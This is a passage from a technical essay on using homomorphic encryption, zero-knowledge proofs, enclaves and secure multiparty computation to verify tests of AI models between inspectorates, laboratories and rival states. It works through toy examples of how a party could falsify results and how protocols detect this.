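But if the laboratory uses a weight of 2, it returns 6, 8 and 86, and the check passes because 5 × 6 + 7 × 8 = 86. The check shows that the laboratory multiplied all three numbers by the same weight, but not which weight it used. It also works only for linear computations, and neural networks contain nonlinear steps.

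Chatel and colleagues use a different code that supports non-linear programs. The client makes several copies of each value and mixes them with challenge values in secret positions. After the computation, the copies must agree, and the challenge results must match answers the client worked out beforehand. With four copies and four challenges, a server can change the result unnoticed only by altering exactly the four copies, and a guess at their positions succeeds one time in 70. Using more positions makes the chance of success negligible. The method adds less than three times the work of the unverified computation.

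Checking the server with challenges suits a client that sends its own program to a cloud company. It works less well for the inspectorate, because working out the challenge answers requires the whole program, including the laboratory's weights. Viand and colleagues find that codes in general cannot handle data supplied by the server, since only the client can make valid codes for new data. Chatel and colleagues also designed their codes for schemes that compute exactly on integers, while the recent language-model systems use CKKS, which computes approximately.

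The laboratory can produce a short proof that it applied the agreed operations to the encrypted questions, and the inspectorate can check this proof without seeing the weights. But unless the laboratory committed to its weights in advance, the proof would be valid for any weights it chose to use.

These proofs take a lot of computation because the two technologies use different kinds of arithmetic. Most proof systems work with numbers modulo a large prime, whereas a single element of a homomorphic ciphertext can be hundreds of kilobytes. The noise-control steps also involve rounding, which proof systems handle badly. In 2023 Viand and colleagues timed a small program that subtracted a private number from an encrypted one, squared the result and cleaned up the noise. The encrypted computation took 0.014 seconds, but proving it with one well-known system took more than ten minutes, about 45,000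 times as long. Checking the proof took only two milliseconds.

Proving has become faster since. *Batch, Pack, and Prove* (Cascudo, Costache and colleagues, 2026) tailors a proof system to CKKS and tests it on three small neural networks, each with 30 inputs, two hidden layers and two outputs. The largest needs 192 ciphertext multiplications and classifies 4,096 samples at once. Proving that its rounding steps were done correctly took 5 minutes 54 seconds on a single processor thread, compared with 1 minute 24 seconds for the smallest network. The team's 2025 method would have taken an estimated 80 minutes or more for the largest network, on up to 48 threads.

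Cascudo and colleagues measured only the rounding proofs from end to end. They estimated the rest from its components, and part of it adds about 160 megabytes to each proof. They left a full measurement of the verifier's work for later. More importantly for an inspection, their proofs do not yet hide the server's data. They name a server with a proprietary model as a future application and expect standard techniques to be enough to hide that data.

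Small parts of a homomorphic computation can already be proved quickly, but a whole computation needs a great many such proofs. *BioZKFHE* (2026), a system for matching encrypted biometric records, takes 47 to 171 milliseconds to prove a small piece of a ciphertext multiplication and about a millisecond to check the proof.

Some researchers have tried having the server compute the proof under encryption, from the hidden data instead of the bulky ciphertexts. According to Cascudo and colleagues, this can be faster, but it does not work with CKKS and is vulnerable to a server that learns whether its proofs pass. Checking the proof also requires decryption, so a treaty body without the key would have to rely on someone who had it.

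Enclaves add far less overhead. The processor attests to the program it ran, and because the data stays encrypted throughout, the enclave has no user secrets to protect. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (Drean, Jepsen and colleagues, 2024) therefore presents Argos, an enclave that guarantees only integrity. Many attacks on enclaves steal signing keys by spying on a shared processor, so Argos keeps those keys on a separate security chip. It added an average overhead of 3% to homomorphic computation, and less than 8% in more complex applications.

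Argos excludes physical attacks from its threat model, which is a serious gap when the suspect owns the building and the machine. Its prototype runs on ordinary Intel processors, while the fastest encrypted language models run on graphics chips. The attestation would still not show whether the laboratory loaded the right weights.

### The cost of running a language model under encryption

The fastest of these systems can now run a small modern language model in minutes. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents software that divides encrypted computations among several graphics chips. That team and Fan and colleagues each timed one pass of Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, over 128 encrypted tokens. Kanpak and Unat took on the harder task of generating text, with a server that chooses each new token under encryption without learning which one it chose, but they used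 GPT-2 small, a much older and smaller model.

| Source | Computation | Chips | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | One pass of Llama-3-8B | One Nvidia H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| You and colleagues | One pass of Llama-3-8B | Eight Nvidia H100s | 25.3 seconds |
| Fan and colleagues | One pass of Llama-3-8B | One Nvidia H100 | 366.4 seconds |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small, processing the prompt | One Nvidia H100 | 4,630 seconds |
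| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small, each new token | One Nvidia H100 | 544 seconds |

A multiple-choice question needs roughly one forward pass. At the speed that You and colleagues report, an inspectorate could therefore ask Llama-3-8B 100 short questions in under three hours on one chip, or in about 42 minutes on eight. An encrypted multiple-choice test of a model that size would already be practical if secrecy were the only requirement.

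For written answers, Kanpak and Unat calculate that Llama-3-8B would spend 0.44 hours, or about 26 minutes, on bootstrapping alone for each new token, even with a short text and every optimization they found. At that rate, 100 answers of 200 tokens each would take one chip about a year, though a hundred chips working on separate questions could finish in about four days. The models that inspectorates most want to test are much larger. The most revealing tests of dangerous skills may also let a model run code or browse the web, but ordinary software cannot act on encrypted commands.

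The client could shorten the server's work by decrypting each result, choosing the next token itself and sending it back encrypted. Kanpak and Unat found that this saved only 2.2% of the server's time per token and kept the client online for 4.72 hours to produce 16 tokens. This arrangement would also let a dishonest server study how the client reacts to each result.

Encryption also changes the model slightly. CKKS can only add and multiply, so engineers replace other functions with polynomials that are accurate within a chosen range of inputs. Fan and colleagues set their ranges from two collections of general text, with safety margins, and acknowledge that this cannot guarantee that every input stays within them. A laboratory preparing for an inspection could choose ranges that let the model work on everyday text but break down on technical biology. If the inspectorate agreed to the program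 without testing the ranges, the server would run that program correctly, but the results would come from a sabotaged model.

Fan and colleagues do not consider a server that departs from the protocol, and Kanpak and Unat assume that the server follows it. Their timings therefore cover only secrecy, and proving integrity would take additional time. The largest network that Cascudo and colleagues tested is only two multiplications deep and needs no bootstrapping. Generating one new token with GPT-2 small takes 1,072 bootstraps, each a long encrypted computation that the laboratory would have to prove it ran correctly.

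## Secure multiparty computation when a party deviates

With homomorphic encryption, one side does all the computing and the other can only check what comes back. In secure multiparty computation (MPC), both sides compute, so each could in principle check the other, depending on the protocol. The more common protocols, which have lower overhead, hide the inputs but don't stop a participant from falsifying the result. Protocols with higher overhead let an honest participant detect this.

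### Splitting the score

Many MPC protocols use secret sharing, which splits a value into pieces that individually reveal nothing about it. In additive secret sharing, the pieces add up to the value. The arithmetic below is modulo 101, which means each result is the remainder after division by 101. Results therefore run from 0 to 100, like the scores on the test.

The laboratory's score of 70 can be split by picking a random number, say 90, and adding 81 to it, because 90 + 81 = 171, which leaves a remainder of 70 when divided by 101. The inspectorate holds 90 and the laboratory holds 81. The laboratory cannot work out the score from its 81, because the other share could equally well be any number from 0 to 100, and each would give a different score.

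Nobody has to know the 70 to split it, because the parties can compute on shares from the start. Suppose the model earned 30 points on the first half of the test and 40 on the second. The inspectorate holds 60 and the laboratory 71 as shares of the 30, and the inspectorate holds 30 and the laboratory 10 as shares of the 40. When each party adds its own two shares, the inspectorate gets 90 and the laboratory 81, which are shares of 70, and neither party has seen a score.

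Multiplication requires the parties to exchange messages. The standard method uses a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers and their product, all prepared in advance and held in shares. Suppose the laboratory's weight is 12, the inspectorate's question is the number 8, and the triple is 10, 5 and 50. The parties reveal the differences 12 − 10 = 2 and 8 − 5 = 3. The random 10 hides the weight from the inspectorate, and the random 5 hides the question from the laboratory. The product is then

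50 + (3 × 10) + (2 × 5) + (2 × 3) = 96 = 12 × 8.

Since the 2 and the 3 are now public, each party can compute its share of the 96 by itself.

At the end, the parties reveal their shares of the score and add them. The laboratory can cheat here by adding 71 to its share of 81. That gives 152, which leaves 51, so it announces 51. The inspectorate adds 90 and 51 and gets 141, which leaves a score of 40, within the limit of 50. It has no reason to be suspicious, because 51 is as plausible a share as 81. The laboratory doesn't need to know the true score. Adding 71 is the same as subtracting 30, so any score from 30 to 80 passes.

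Recent research systems have the same weakness. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that lets a model owner and a data owner jointly check whether small changes to the data could change the model's answer. In the last step, the model owner sends its share of the result to the data owner, who adds the two shares and declares the model robust if the total is positive. A model owner could get a fragile model declared robust by adding a large enough number to its share. Song and colleagues prove security only on the assumption that both sides follow the protocol, and the "verification" in their title covers only the network's behaviour.

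### Semi-honest, malicious and covert adversaries

Cryptographers define security by stating what kind of adversary a protocol withstands.

A *semi-honest* adversary follows every step of the protocol but tries to learn secrets from what it sees. A protocol secure against such an adversary guarantees only that the inputs stay confidential. In their survey with benchmarks, *SoK: Demystifying the multiverse of MPC protocols*, De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) write that integrity in this setting is "guaranteed by assumption". A laboratory that adds 71 to its share is no longer semi-honest, so the security theorem does not apply. Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, consider semi-honest security suitable only for parties who essentially trust each other.

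A *malicious* adversary may deviate from the protocol in any way. Cryptographers define security against it by comparison with an imaginary trusted party who collects everyone's inputs, runs the agreed function and hands out the results. A protocol is secure if an adversary can do no more harm in it than it could with the trusted party. The definition covers correctness as well as secrecy, because an adversary can't alter the trusted party's computation. Malicious security doesn't stop an adversary from submitting a false input, or from receiving its own result first and then halting the protocol before the others get theirs, because the adversary could do both even with the trusted party.

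In 2007, Aumann and Lindell introduced the *covert* adversary, which is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They think this describes many "business, financial, political and diplomatic settings". A protocol secure against covert adversaries has a deterrence factor, ε. Roughly, the honest parties must detect cheating with a probability of at least ε times the probability that the adversary cheats successfully. The required detection probability depends on the probability of cheating because a party that cheats in one run out of 100 can't be caught in half of all runs. The definition also requires that honest parties are practically never accused of cheating.

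Covert security allows some cheating to succeed, and a successful cheater may falsify the result and learn the other side's secrets. Aumann and Lindell define three versions. In the weakest, the adversary can base its decision to cheat on the honest side's inputs. In the strongest, it must decide without knowing them, and it learns nothing if it is caught. With ε = 1, the strongest version is equivalent to malicious security.

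If a party gains G from an undetected cheat and loses L if exposed, it expects to gain from cheating whenever (1 − ε)G is greater than εL. Deterrence therefore requires L to be at least G when ε = 1/2, but only at least G/9 when ε = 9/10. A company that could lose its licence would probably be deterred at either value of ε. A state that believed a hidden military model would be decisive might accept the risk, so an inspectorate would have to judge the other side's motives before relying on covert security.

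### A garbled circuit that computes the wrong function

Two parties can also compute together with a garbled circuit, a method due to the computer scientist Andrew Yao. One party, the generator, turns the agreed program into a circuit of logical gates and encrypts it, and the other, the evaluator, runs it. Suppose the laboratory is the generator, the inspectorate is the evaluator, and the circuit has a single "and" gate. The gate returns 1, for "violation", if the model has a certain skill (the laboratory's secret bit) and the test covers that skill (the inspectorate's secret bit).

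The laboratory picks two random keys for each wire, one standing for 0 and one for 1. For each of the four combinations of input bits, it writes a row containing the output key for that combination, encrypted with the two matching input keys. It then shuffles the rows. The laboratory sends the inspectorate the key for the laboratory's own bit. The inspectorate gets the key for its bit by oblivious transfer, a protocol in which the receiver chooses one of two items and the sender doesn't learn which. With those two keys the inspectorate can decrypt only one row, which contains the key for the result.

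The encryption that protects the laboratory's bit also hides whether the laboratory built the gate correctly. In a correct "and" gate, three rows contain the output key for 0 and one contains the key for 1. If the laboratory puts the key for 0 in all four, the circuit returns "compliant" for every model. Aumann and Lindell warn that a generator may send a circuit for "a completely different function". That function could even output part of the inspectorate's questions, which the laboratory would learn if the inspectorate reported the result back.

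The inspectorate can guard against a wrongly garbled circuit by checking a random sample, a technique called cut-and-choose. In Aumann and Lindell's protocol, the laboratory sends two garbled circuits, and the inspectorate picks one at random for the laboratory to unlock completely. The laboratory has not yet sent the keys for its own input, so unlocking a circuit reveals no secret. If the unlocked circuit is correct, the inspectorate runs the other one. If the laboratory garbled one of the two incorrectly, the inspectorate catches it half the time, so ε is 1/2. Lecture notes from the University of Maryland give the general rule that ℓ circuits, all but one unlocked, yield ε = 1 − 1/ℓ, so ten circuits raise ε to 9/10.

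At that rate, reducing the chance of a successful cheat to one in a trillion would take a trillion circuits. Protocols with malicious security unlock a random selection and run the rest, combining the results so that a cheat succeeds only if every unlocked circuit is right and every other circuit is wrong. The laboratory then has to guess the whole selection, and with 40 circuits its chance of doing so is about one in a trillion (2<sup>−40</sup>). De Viti and colleagues treat 40 as the minimum for this kind of security. They add that parties who run the same function many times, as an inspectorate would with 100 questions, can spread the checks over all the runs and use fewer circuits for each.

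Sampling can still fail if the keys are not fixed in advance. Aumann and Lindell point out that a generator could, at least in theory, build a circuit that works with two sets of keys, one for the agreed function and one for a different function. It would supply the first set for the circuits that the evaluator inspects and the second set for the circuit that the evaluator runs. Their protocol prevents this by making the generator commit to the keys for its own input when it sends the circuits.

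### Tags that a cheat cannot adjust

Parties who compute on shares can check each other with secret tags. *Multiparty Computation from Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption*, by Damgård, Pastro and colleagues, presents the SPDZ protocol, in which every shared value has a tag equal to the value multiplied by a secret key. The key is also split into shares among the parties, so no party knows it.

Suppose the key is 7 modulo 101, with a share of 60 for the inspectorate and 48 for the laboratory. The true score is 70, so its tag is 7 × 70 = 490, or 86 modulo 101. The inspectorate's share of the tag is 50 and the laboratory's is 36. After they open the score, each party multiplies it by its share of the key and subtracts its share of the tag. If the opened score is 70, the inspectorate gets 9 and the laboratory gets 92. These add up to 0 modulo 101, so the check passes. If the laboratory has changed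 the score to 40, the inspectorate gets 27 and the laboratory gets 66. The total is 93, so the inspectorate rejects the result.

To pass the check, the laboratory would have to add 93 to its share of the tag. This is the key, 7, multiplied by the 71 it added to the score, since 7 × 71 = 497, which leaves a remainder of 93 when divided by 101. If the key were 8, the right number would be 63. Each of the 101 possible keys requires a different adjustment, and the laboratory knows nothing about which key is real, so its guess succeeds one time in 101. The parties must also commit to their results before revealing them. Otherwise the laboratory could wait to see the inspectorate's 27 and then announce 74, which would make the total 101.

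Practical protocols use much larger numbers. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) specifies arithmetic modulo the prime 2<sup>61</sup> − 1, about 2.3 quintillion, with three tags for each value. A cheating party would guess one key correctly about once in 2.3 quintillion attempts, and all three about once in 10<sup>55</sup>.

This works only if the modulus is prime. Processors calculate fastest modulo a power of two, such as 2<sup>64</sup>, but the tags are weak there. For example, modulo 8 the laboratory could add 4 to a value. The tag would then have to change by 4 times the key, which is 0 if the key is even and 4 if it is odd, so the laboratory has a one-in-two chance of guessing the right change. According to De Viti and colleagues, protocols that calculate modulo a power of two solve this by adding bits to every number, and s extra bits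 reduce the chance of a successful cheat to 2<sup>−s</sup>. SPDZ2k is a version of SPDZ built for this kind of arithmetic.

Tags detect changes to a value, but they can't help if the value was wrong before the parties tagged it. If the laboratory corrupted the Beaver triple to 10, 5 and 51, the product of 12 and 8 would come out as 97, with a valid tag. The parties therefore test their triples beforehand, in a step called sacrifice. They open some at random, check the multiplication, and throw those triples away.

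SPDZ does this preparation before the parties enter their inputs or even choose a function, and then performs the actual computation much faster. Damgård and colleagues designed it to withstand cheating by all but one of the parties. An inspectorate that runs SPDZ with a laboratory therefore needs to trust only itself.

### What an honest participant can conclude

MPC can provide integrity as well as confidentiality. If an inspectorate takes part in a protocol with malicious security and the protocol finishes without an alarm, then, except with negligible probability, the result is the output of the agreed program on the inputs that the two sides entered. De Viti and colleagues define output integrity to mean that the honest parties obtain the correct output, or the protocol stops because it has detected cheating. The inspectorate does not have to rely on the laboratory's good faith or on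 a chip manufacturer for this guarantee.

A system labelled "MPC" may or may not offer this assurance. *CryptDough* (2026), a system for analysing shared data, supports two semi-honest protocols and two with malicious security. *Secure Multiparty Generative AI* (Shrestha, Ravichandran and Kim, 2024) uses the term more loosely. It describes its computations as "confidential and verifiable", but each server receives its part of the model's weights in readable form. Three servers repeat each piece of work, and the client accepts the result only if a majority of them agree, so integrity depends on trusting the majority.

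Malicious security does not check the inputs themselves, so catching a laboratory that enters its older model takes evidence from outside the protocol.

### Convincing people who took no part

The assurance also does not extend to outsiders. The inspectorate could later show a treaty body the score of 70, the tag of 86 and the key of 7, which are consistent with one another. But a score of 40 and a tag of 78 are also consistent with that key, and anyone who knows the key can compute such a pair. The tag was evidence for the inspectorate only because the laboratory did not know the key when it revealed its share. The inspectorate and the laboratory could therefore have conspired to report a false score and produced matching records.

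A publicly auditable protocol closes this gap. *Publicly Auditable Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Baum, Damgård and Orlandi, 2014) extended SPDZ so that anyone with the transcript can check the output, even if every computing party was corrupt. The parties publish commitments that an outsider can add together without opening them. For example, an auditor could combine the commitments to 30 and 40 into a commitment to 70, then check that the announced score matches it. The main phase of the computation requires about twice as much work as in SPDZ. *Efficient, UC-secure and Publicly Auditable MPC from OLE & VOLE-in-the-head* (Baum and Zok, 2026) replaced the older commitments with a kind that does not depend on public-key cryptography.

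In the basic covert model, an honest party that catches another party cheating also can't prove it to outsiders, such as a judge. Asharov and Orlandi's *Calling Out Cheaters* adds a certificate that the honest party gets when it detects cheating and can then publish. The Maryland notes also require that the certificate not reveal anyone's inputs and that nobody be able to forge one against an honest party. Both requirements would matter a great deal between hostile states.

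### Leaving before the verdict

At the end of the toy protocol, the inspectorate sends its share of 90. The laboratory adds its own 81, sees that the score is 70, and disconnects. It now knows the verdict, while the inspectorate has only a random number. Cryptographers call a protocol fair if either every party learns the result or none does. Aumann and Lindell write that fairness cannot be guaranteed in their setting, where no honest majority can be assumed. Two parties never have an honest majority if one of them cheats. A state that sees an unfavourable verdict first can therefore stop the protocol before its rival sees it.

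The parties could let only the inspectorate receive the result, as Song and colleagues do with their data owner. The laboratory then couldn't see the verdict before deciding whether to continue. But a laboratory whose own tests suggest its model will fail could still refuse to take part from the beginning. The laboratory would also have to trust the inspectorate to report the verdict truthfully, unless the protocol is publicly auditable.

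A treaty could instead count an interrupted test as a failed one, but only if everyone can tell who interrupted it. With two parties, both know who stopped, but outsiders hear each blame the other. With three or more, the participants themselves may not know. If three states run SPDZ and their check values don't add up to 0, the honest ones learn that somebody cheated but not who, so any of the three could block repeated inspections without being identified. Protocols with *identifiable abort* prevent this by exposing at least one cheater whenever they stop.

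A state that such a protocol identifies could still claim that its computer crashed. Aumann and Lindell largely dismiss this excuse because each party can save its inputs, random numbers and incoming messages to disk before it sends anything, then restart and continue where it left off. They offer a variant of their definition in which stopping early never counts as cheating, but it makes the protocol less efficient. Governments would probably need to agree on a grace period for genuine failures.

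Identifying the party that cheated doesn't give the others the missing result. De Viti and colleagues report a proof that no protocol can guarantee a result when half or more of the parties may be corrupt. Protocols that do guarantee one therefore need additional trust. *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (2025) describes servers that can finish the computation even if all but two of them cheat, but they need the help of a third party that everyone trusts to follow the protocol. In *Publicly Accountable Robust Multi-Party Computation* (2022), Rivinius, Reisert and colleagues aim for a protocol in which everyone can identify a cheating party, and that party can neither force a restart nor withhold the result. This also requires enough of the computing parties to be honest.

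### The price of malicious security

Most researchers who run neural networks under MPC still assume semi-honest parties. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025), a survey of private computation with language models and similar networks, calls this the common assumption. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (November 2026) makes the same assumption, "like most work on secure inference".

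The overhead of malicious security varies. Song and colleagues estimated experimentally that, for their robustness check, it increased the time for the main computation from 183 to 586 seconds, about 3.2 times as long, and the data exchanged between parties almost ninefold. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* uses lower figures for an existing family of protocols, based on modelling assumptions rather than measurements: 2.0 times the work on the graphics chip, 2.2 times the prepared material and 2.4 times the energy.

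Malicious security is not always slower than semi-honest security. De Viti and colleagues found that, over a slow network, one protocol with malicious security compared lists of numbers faster than a semi-honest garbled circuit, because the garbled circuit requires sending so much data. The faster protocol required two of its three parties to be honest.

*PrivaDE* is the most complete example of what two mutually suspicious parties can do at present. Wong, Torkamani and colleagues (2026) designed it for a marketplace in which a model's owner wants to know how useful someone's data would be before buying it. Neither side wants to show the other what it has, and either may cheat. The system uses SPDZ2k, but the model is too expensive to run entirely in that protocol, so Wong and colleagues cut down the work in several ways:

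- The model's owner may train a smaller model to imitate the original, and the parties use the smaller one.
- They cut the model into three blocks, and only the first runs in MPC. The model's owner reveals the weights of the middle block to the data owner, who runs it. The model's owner runs the last block.
- Each side proves in zero knowledge that it ran its block correctly, but in the experiments it proves only a random sample of the layers.
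- The data owner picks 50 representative examples out of 1,000, and the parties use only those.

Both parties ran on a single computer, so the times below exclude real network delays. The online time covers the steps that need the real inputs, and the total time also includes the preparation.

| Image collection | Weights in the original | Weights in the smaller model | Online time | Total time | Data exchanged for the first block |
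|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 61,706 | 3,968 | 45.0 seconds | 778 seconds | 402 gigabytes |
| CIFAR-10 | 272,474 | 83,126 | 65.9 seconds | 794 seconds | 347 gigabytes |
| CIFAR-100 | 4,506,276 | 1,727,588 | 873 seconds | 3,360 seconds | 1,355 gigabytes |

The smallest test exchanged about 8 gigabytes for each of its 50 images to run the first block of a model with fewer than 4,000 weights. Transferring the data for all 50 images over a one-gigabit connection would take about 54 minutes. Wong and colleagues do not report how long a semi-honest version would take, so readers cannot tell how much time malicious security adds.

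Some of these shortcuts would be dangerous in an inspection. The smaller model for CIFAR-100 classified 5% of images correctly, compared with 10% for the original, and a laboratory would have reason to submit an imitation that had lost half of the original's dangerous skills. Sampling the proofs also weakens the guarantee. Wong and colleagues prove malicious security for the version in which each side proves every layer, but in their experiments they aimed for a chance of more than 85% of detecting a cheat who falsifies 15% of the examples. A cheat who falsifies fewer is harder to catch. In the MNIST test, the model's owner proves 3 of the last block's 7 layers for 30 of the 50 images, so a single false layer on a single image would be detected only about 26% of the time. One image has little effect on the price in a marketplace, but in an inspection one altered answer could lower a score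 from 51 to 50.

In Wong and colleagues' protocol, one outside authority vouches for the data and another examines the model and publishes commitments to its weights, so the parties cannot choose their inputs freely. Each side also puts down a deposit, which it loses if it leaves the protocol early. Rival states would have to agree on someone they both trusted to hold the deposits, and set the amount high enough that a government would mind losing it.

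If an inspectorate and a laboratory run the computation alone, a single cheating party makes up half of the participants, so they cannot rely on an honest majority. *CryptDough* notes that protocols with malicious security and no honest majority generally have the highest overhead. Adding a third party would allow them to use protocols with less overhead, provided that no two of the three cheat together.

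## Non-collusion when the parties answer to states

A three-party protocol that fails if two parties cheat together rests on a *non-collusion assumption*. More generally, a protocol has n computing parties and a threshold t, and its security theorem applies only to an adversary who controls at most t parties. If t + 1 parties collude, they can usually pool their shares and read every input. With two parties, the only useful threshold is 1. As De Viti and colleagues point out, a threshold of 0 would tolerate no corruption, and a threshold of 2 would leave no honest party to protect.

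Secrecy and correctness can require different numbers of honest parties. *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) describes how a few servers can add up users' private data from shares. The data stay secret as long as one server is honest, but the total is correct only if all of them are. Each server publishes the sum of the shares it received, so a server that adds 1,000 to its own sum adds 1,000 to the total. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh accept this because protecting the total against dishonest servers would weaken privacy and slow the system, and because a system with a few known operators may be able to eject a faulty one.

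Having several servers repeat the same work can protect correctness but weaken secrecy. Shrestha and colleagues give each piece of work to three servers and take the majority answer. They say that one honest server is enough to keep the model secret, which holds if each server has a different piece of the model. But in one of their tests, they cut Llama 3.1 8B into two pieces and gave each piece to three servers. Two colluding servers, one from each group, could have put together about 6.5 billion of the model's 8 billion weights, even if the other four were honest.

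The theorem is the same however the adversary gained control. Two hosts may agree to pool their shares, a court or security service may order them to hand the shares over, or a hacker may copy the shares without either host knowing. In each case one adversary holds both shares, so even a host that never agreed to collude counts as a colluder. Cryptographers do distinguish adversaries by timing. A static adversary picks its victims before the protocol starts, while an adaptive one, such as an intelligence service that keeps trying to break in, can take over more parties during the run. De Viti and colleagues note that protocols do not generally withstand adaptive adversaries.

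The cause still matters when estimating how likely collusion is, because a measure that prevents a deal between the parties may do nothing to stop theft.

### Two rivals with their own secrets

Suppose State A, where the laboratory operates, enters the weights, and its rival State B enters the questions. With a protocol such as SPDZ, each state needs to trust only itself. The non-collusion assumption is then harmless, because if the two states pooled their shares, each would reveal only its own secret to the other.

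Relying on a third party for random numbers brings back the non-collusion assumption. Many fast protocols use up correlated random numbers, such as Beaver triples, and the easiest way to get them is from a third party that hands them out in advance. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) runs language models between two servers 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as the previous best system of its kind. It assumes a "conceptual dealer" for the random material and two servers that do not collude, at most one of which snoops while following the protocol.

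*How to Simulate It in Isabelle* (2018), a paper on checking MPC security proofs by computer, includes a multiplication protocol small enough to show what a dealer could do. Let the weight be 12 and the question be 8, with all arithmetic modulo 101.

1. The helper picks 10, 5 and 20. It gives State A the 10 and the 20, and gives State B the 5 and a 30, which is 10 × 5 − 20.
2. State A sends 12 + 10 = 22, and State B sends 8 − 5 = 3.
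3. State A computes 12 × 3 − 20 = 16, and State B computes 22 × 5 − 30 = 80.

The results are shares of the product, since 16 + 80 = 96 = 12 × 8. Each message hides a secret behind a number that the other state doesn't know, but the helper knows both numbers. If it tells State B the 10, State B subtracts that from 22 and has the weight. If it tells State A the 5, State A adds that to 3 and has the question. The helper can also falsify the result on its own. If it gives State B 60 instead of 30, State B's share becomes 50 and the product becomes 66. This doesn't contradict the paper's theorem, which assumes a trusted helper and parties who follow the protocol. *LRD-MPC* (2026), a method for running neural networks faster under MPC, gives the same condition for Beaver triples, where the published differences reveal nothing because the random values are "unknown to all MPC parties".

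The two states could catch a wrong number by testing a sample of the random material, as SPDZ does, but no test would catch a leak, because the 10 works equally well whether or not State B knows it. In a protocol with secret tags, a helper that also deals out the tag key could give that key to State A, which could then attach a valid tag to a false score.

*Secure Multi-Party Computation with a Helper* (2015) notes that protocols often treat helpers as trusted entities, while its own protocol requires no more trust in the helper than in any other party. That is an improvement, but the helper could still collude with one state against the other. De Viti and colleagues describe ways for the parties to generate the random numbers themselves, using oblivious transfer or homomorphic encryption. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh identify this step as the resource-intensive part of such protocols. Rival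 states should probably do it anyway, since they can do the work before an inspection and would otherwise need a helper that neither could ever bribe, pressure or hack.

### Two states holding someone else's secret

Now suppose a laboratory in a smaller country splits its weights between State A and State B, which run the test together. The weight of 12 becomes 55 and 58, which add up to 12 modulo 101. Neither number alone reveals the weight, but the laboratory holds no share, so the two states can combine theirs and recover the weight without its help.

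Choosing rival states as hosts lowers the chance of a deal between them, but rivals can still have interests in common. The two leading AI powers might both want to know how far a third country has got, or to copy its model. Rivalry may well raise the chance of theft, because it gives each host a reason to spy on the other. State A already has one share, 55, and needs only to steal the other, 58. If each state independently has a 10% chance each year of copying the other's share, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9<sup>2</sup>, or 19%, in one year and about 65% over five.

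### Two companies under one government

Most practical experience with split hosting comes from private statistics. In 2020 Apple and Google added COVID-19 exposure warnings to phones. So that health authorities could measure how well these worked, the phones sent Prio-style shares to two servers. A diagram published by MITRE (2023), a research organisation that took part, shows one server at the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), an American nonprofit, and the other at the US National Institutes of Health.

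*Exposure Notifications Private Analytics* (Geoghegan 2022) defines non-collusion to mean that "no single organization controls both" servers. The team therefore put one on Amazon's cloud and the other on Google's, although a program in one cloud then needed four credential exchanges to fetch a file from the other. This keeps any one company from holding both shares, but it protects less well against the American government, which ran one server and had legal authority over the operator of the other. ISRG's *Introducing Prio Services* had promised that users would not "just have to trust" that they were safe from threats including a government collecting data for mass surveillance. Against the American government, that promise depended on ISRG alone. This may have been acceptable for statistics about phone alerts, which are far less useful to an intelligence service than the weights of a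 leading model.

ISRG's later service, Divvi Up, has processed more than 4.5 billion reports, including measurements from the Firefox browser. ISRG runs one server, and the subscriber runs the other. In *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here*, Jones and Geoghegan (2026) justify this split by saying that the operators have separate infrastructure and independent incentives and oversight. They say the hardest barrier to such systems was finding an independent organisation willing to run the second server. They also say Firefox users get "publicly verifiable" guarantees. Outsiders can inspect the open-source software that handles the shares, but they cannot observe whether the two operators have exchanged shares.

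*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* is much stricter about who counts as independent. It assumes a worst case throughout, in which the prover is "a colluding pact of a government and all its domestic companies", and so is the verifier. Under that assumption, an inspector should count governments instead of hosts. Ten cloud companies in one country are a single party, so a protocol that splits a secret among them has n = 1.

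A rival state should assume that a government can make its companies collude, because it cannot tell whether a company received a secret order or obeyed it. This assumption will often be too pessimistic, since companies sometimes refuse their governments and courts sometimes back them. Within one country, the value of splitting a laboratory's weights between two separately owned hosts depends more on whom the laboratory is hiding them from. The split gives real protection against thieves and competitors. If the laboratory wants to keep its weights from its own government's inspectorate, it has to rely on the laws that restrain the inspectorate, because using two domestic hosts adds little beyond making the government serve two orders.

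### A neutral third host

State A and State B could bring in a neutral country or an international agency as a third party and use a protocol designed for an honest majority, in which at most one of the three parties is corrupt (n = 3, t = 1). Many such protocols use replicated secret sharing, in which each party holds several pieces of every value. For example, the laboratory's true score of 70 could be split into 45, 60 and 66, which add up to 70 modulo 101.

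| Host | Pieces it holds | Piece it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| State A | 45 and 60 | 66 |
| State B | 60 and 66 | 45 |
| Neutral host | 66 and 45 | 60 |

Any two hosts can work out the score together, though none can do so alone. This makes secrets easier to steal than in the two-party version, where State A needed the missing piece from State B. Here it can get that piece from the neutral host, which may have much weaker defences against a large state's hackers.

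Two colluders can also forge the result. When the hosts open the score, State B needs the value 45, and both State A and the neutral host send it. If State A alone sends 15 instead, State B sees two different numbers and stops. If both send 15, State B adds 15, 60 and 66 modulo 101, gets 40, and records a pass. State B has followed every step and has no grounds for suspicion.

If State A gains control of the neutral host, by whatever means, it can fake a pass and read State B's questions. If State B does, it can read the weights. In return for this risk, the states get lower overhead, and some protocols with an honest majority can deliver a result even if one party quits. The trade may be worthwhile if both states trust the neutral host's security as much as its good faith.

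| Arrangement | What exposes the secrets | What forges the result |
|---|---|---|
| Two rivals with their own secrets, maliciously secure, no helper | The owner's own leak, or a break-in at the owner | Control of the state that is checking |
| The same, with a helper | The helper and one state | The helper and one state, if the helper knows the tag key |
| Two states holding a third party's secret | A deal or one theft | One host in a semi-honest protocol, both in a maliciously secure one |
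| Two companies under one government | Orders from that government | Orders to one company in a semi-honest protocol, to both in a maliciously secure one |
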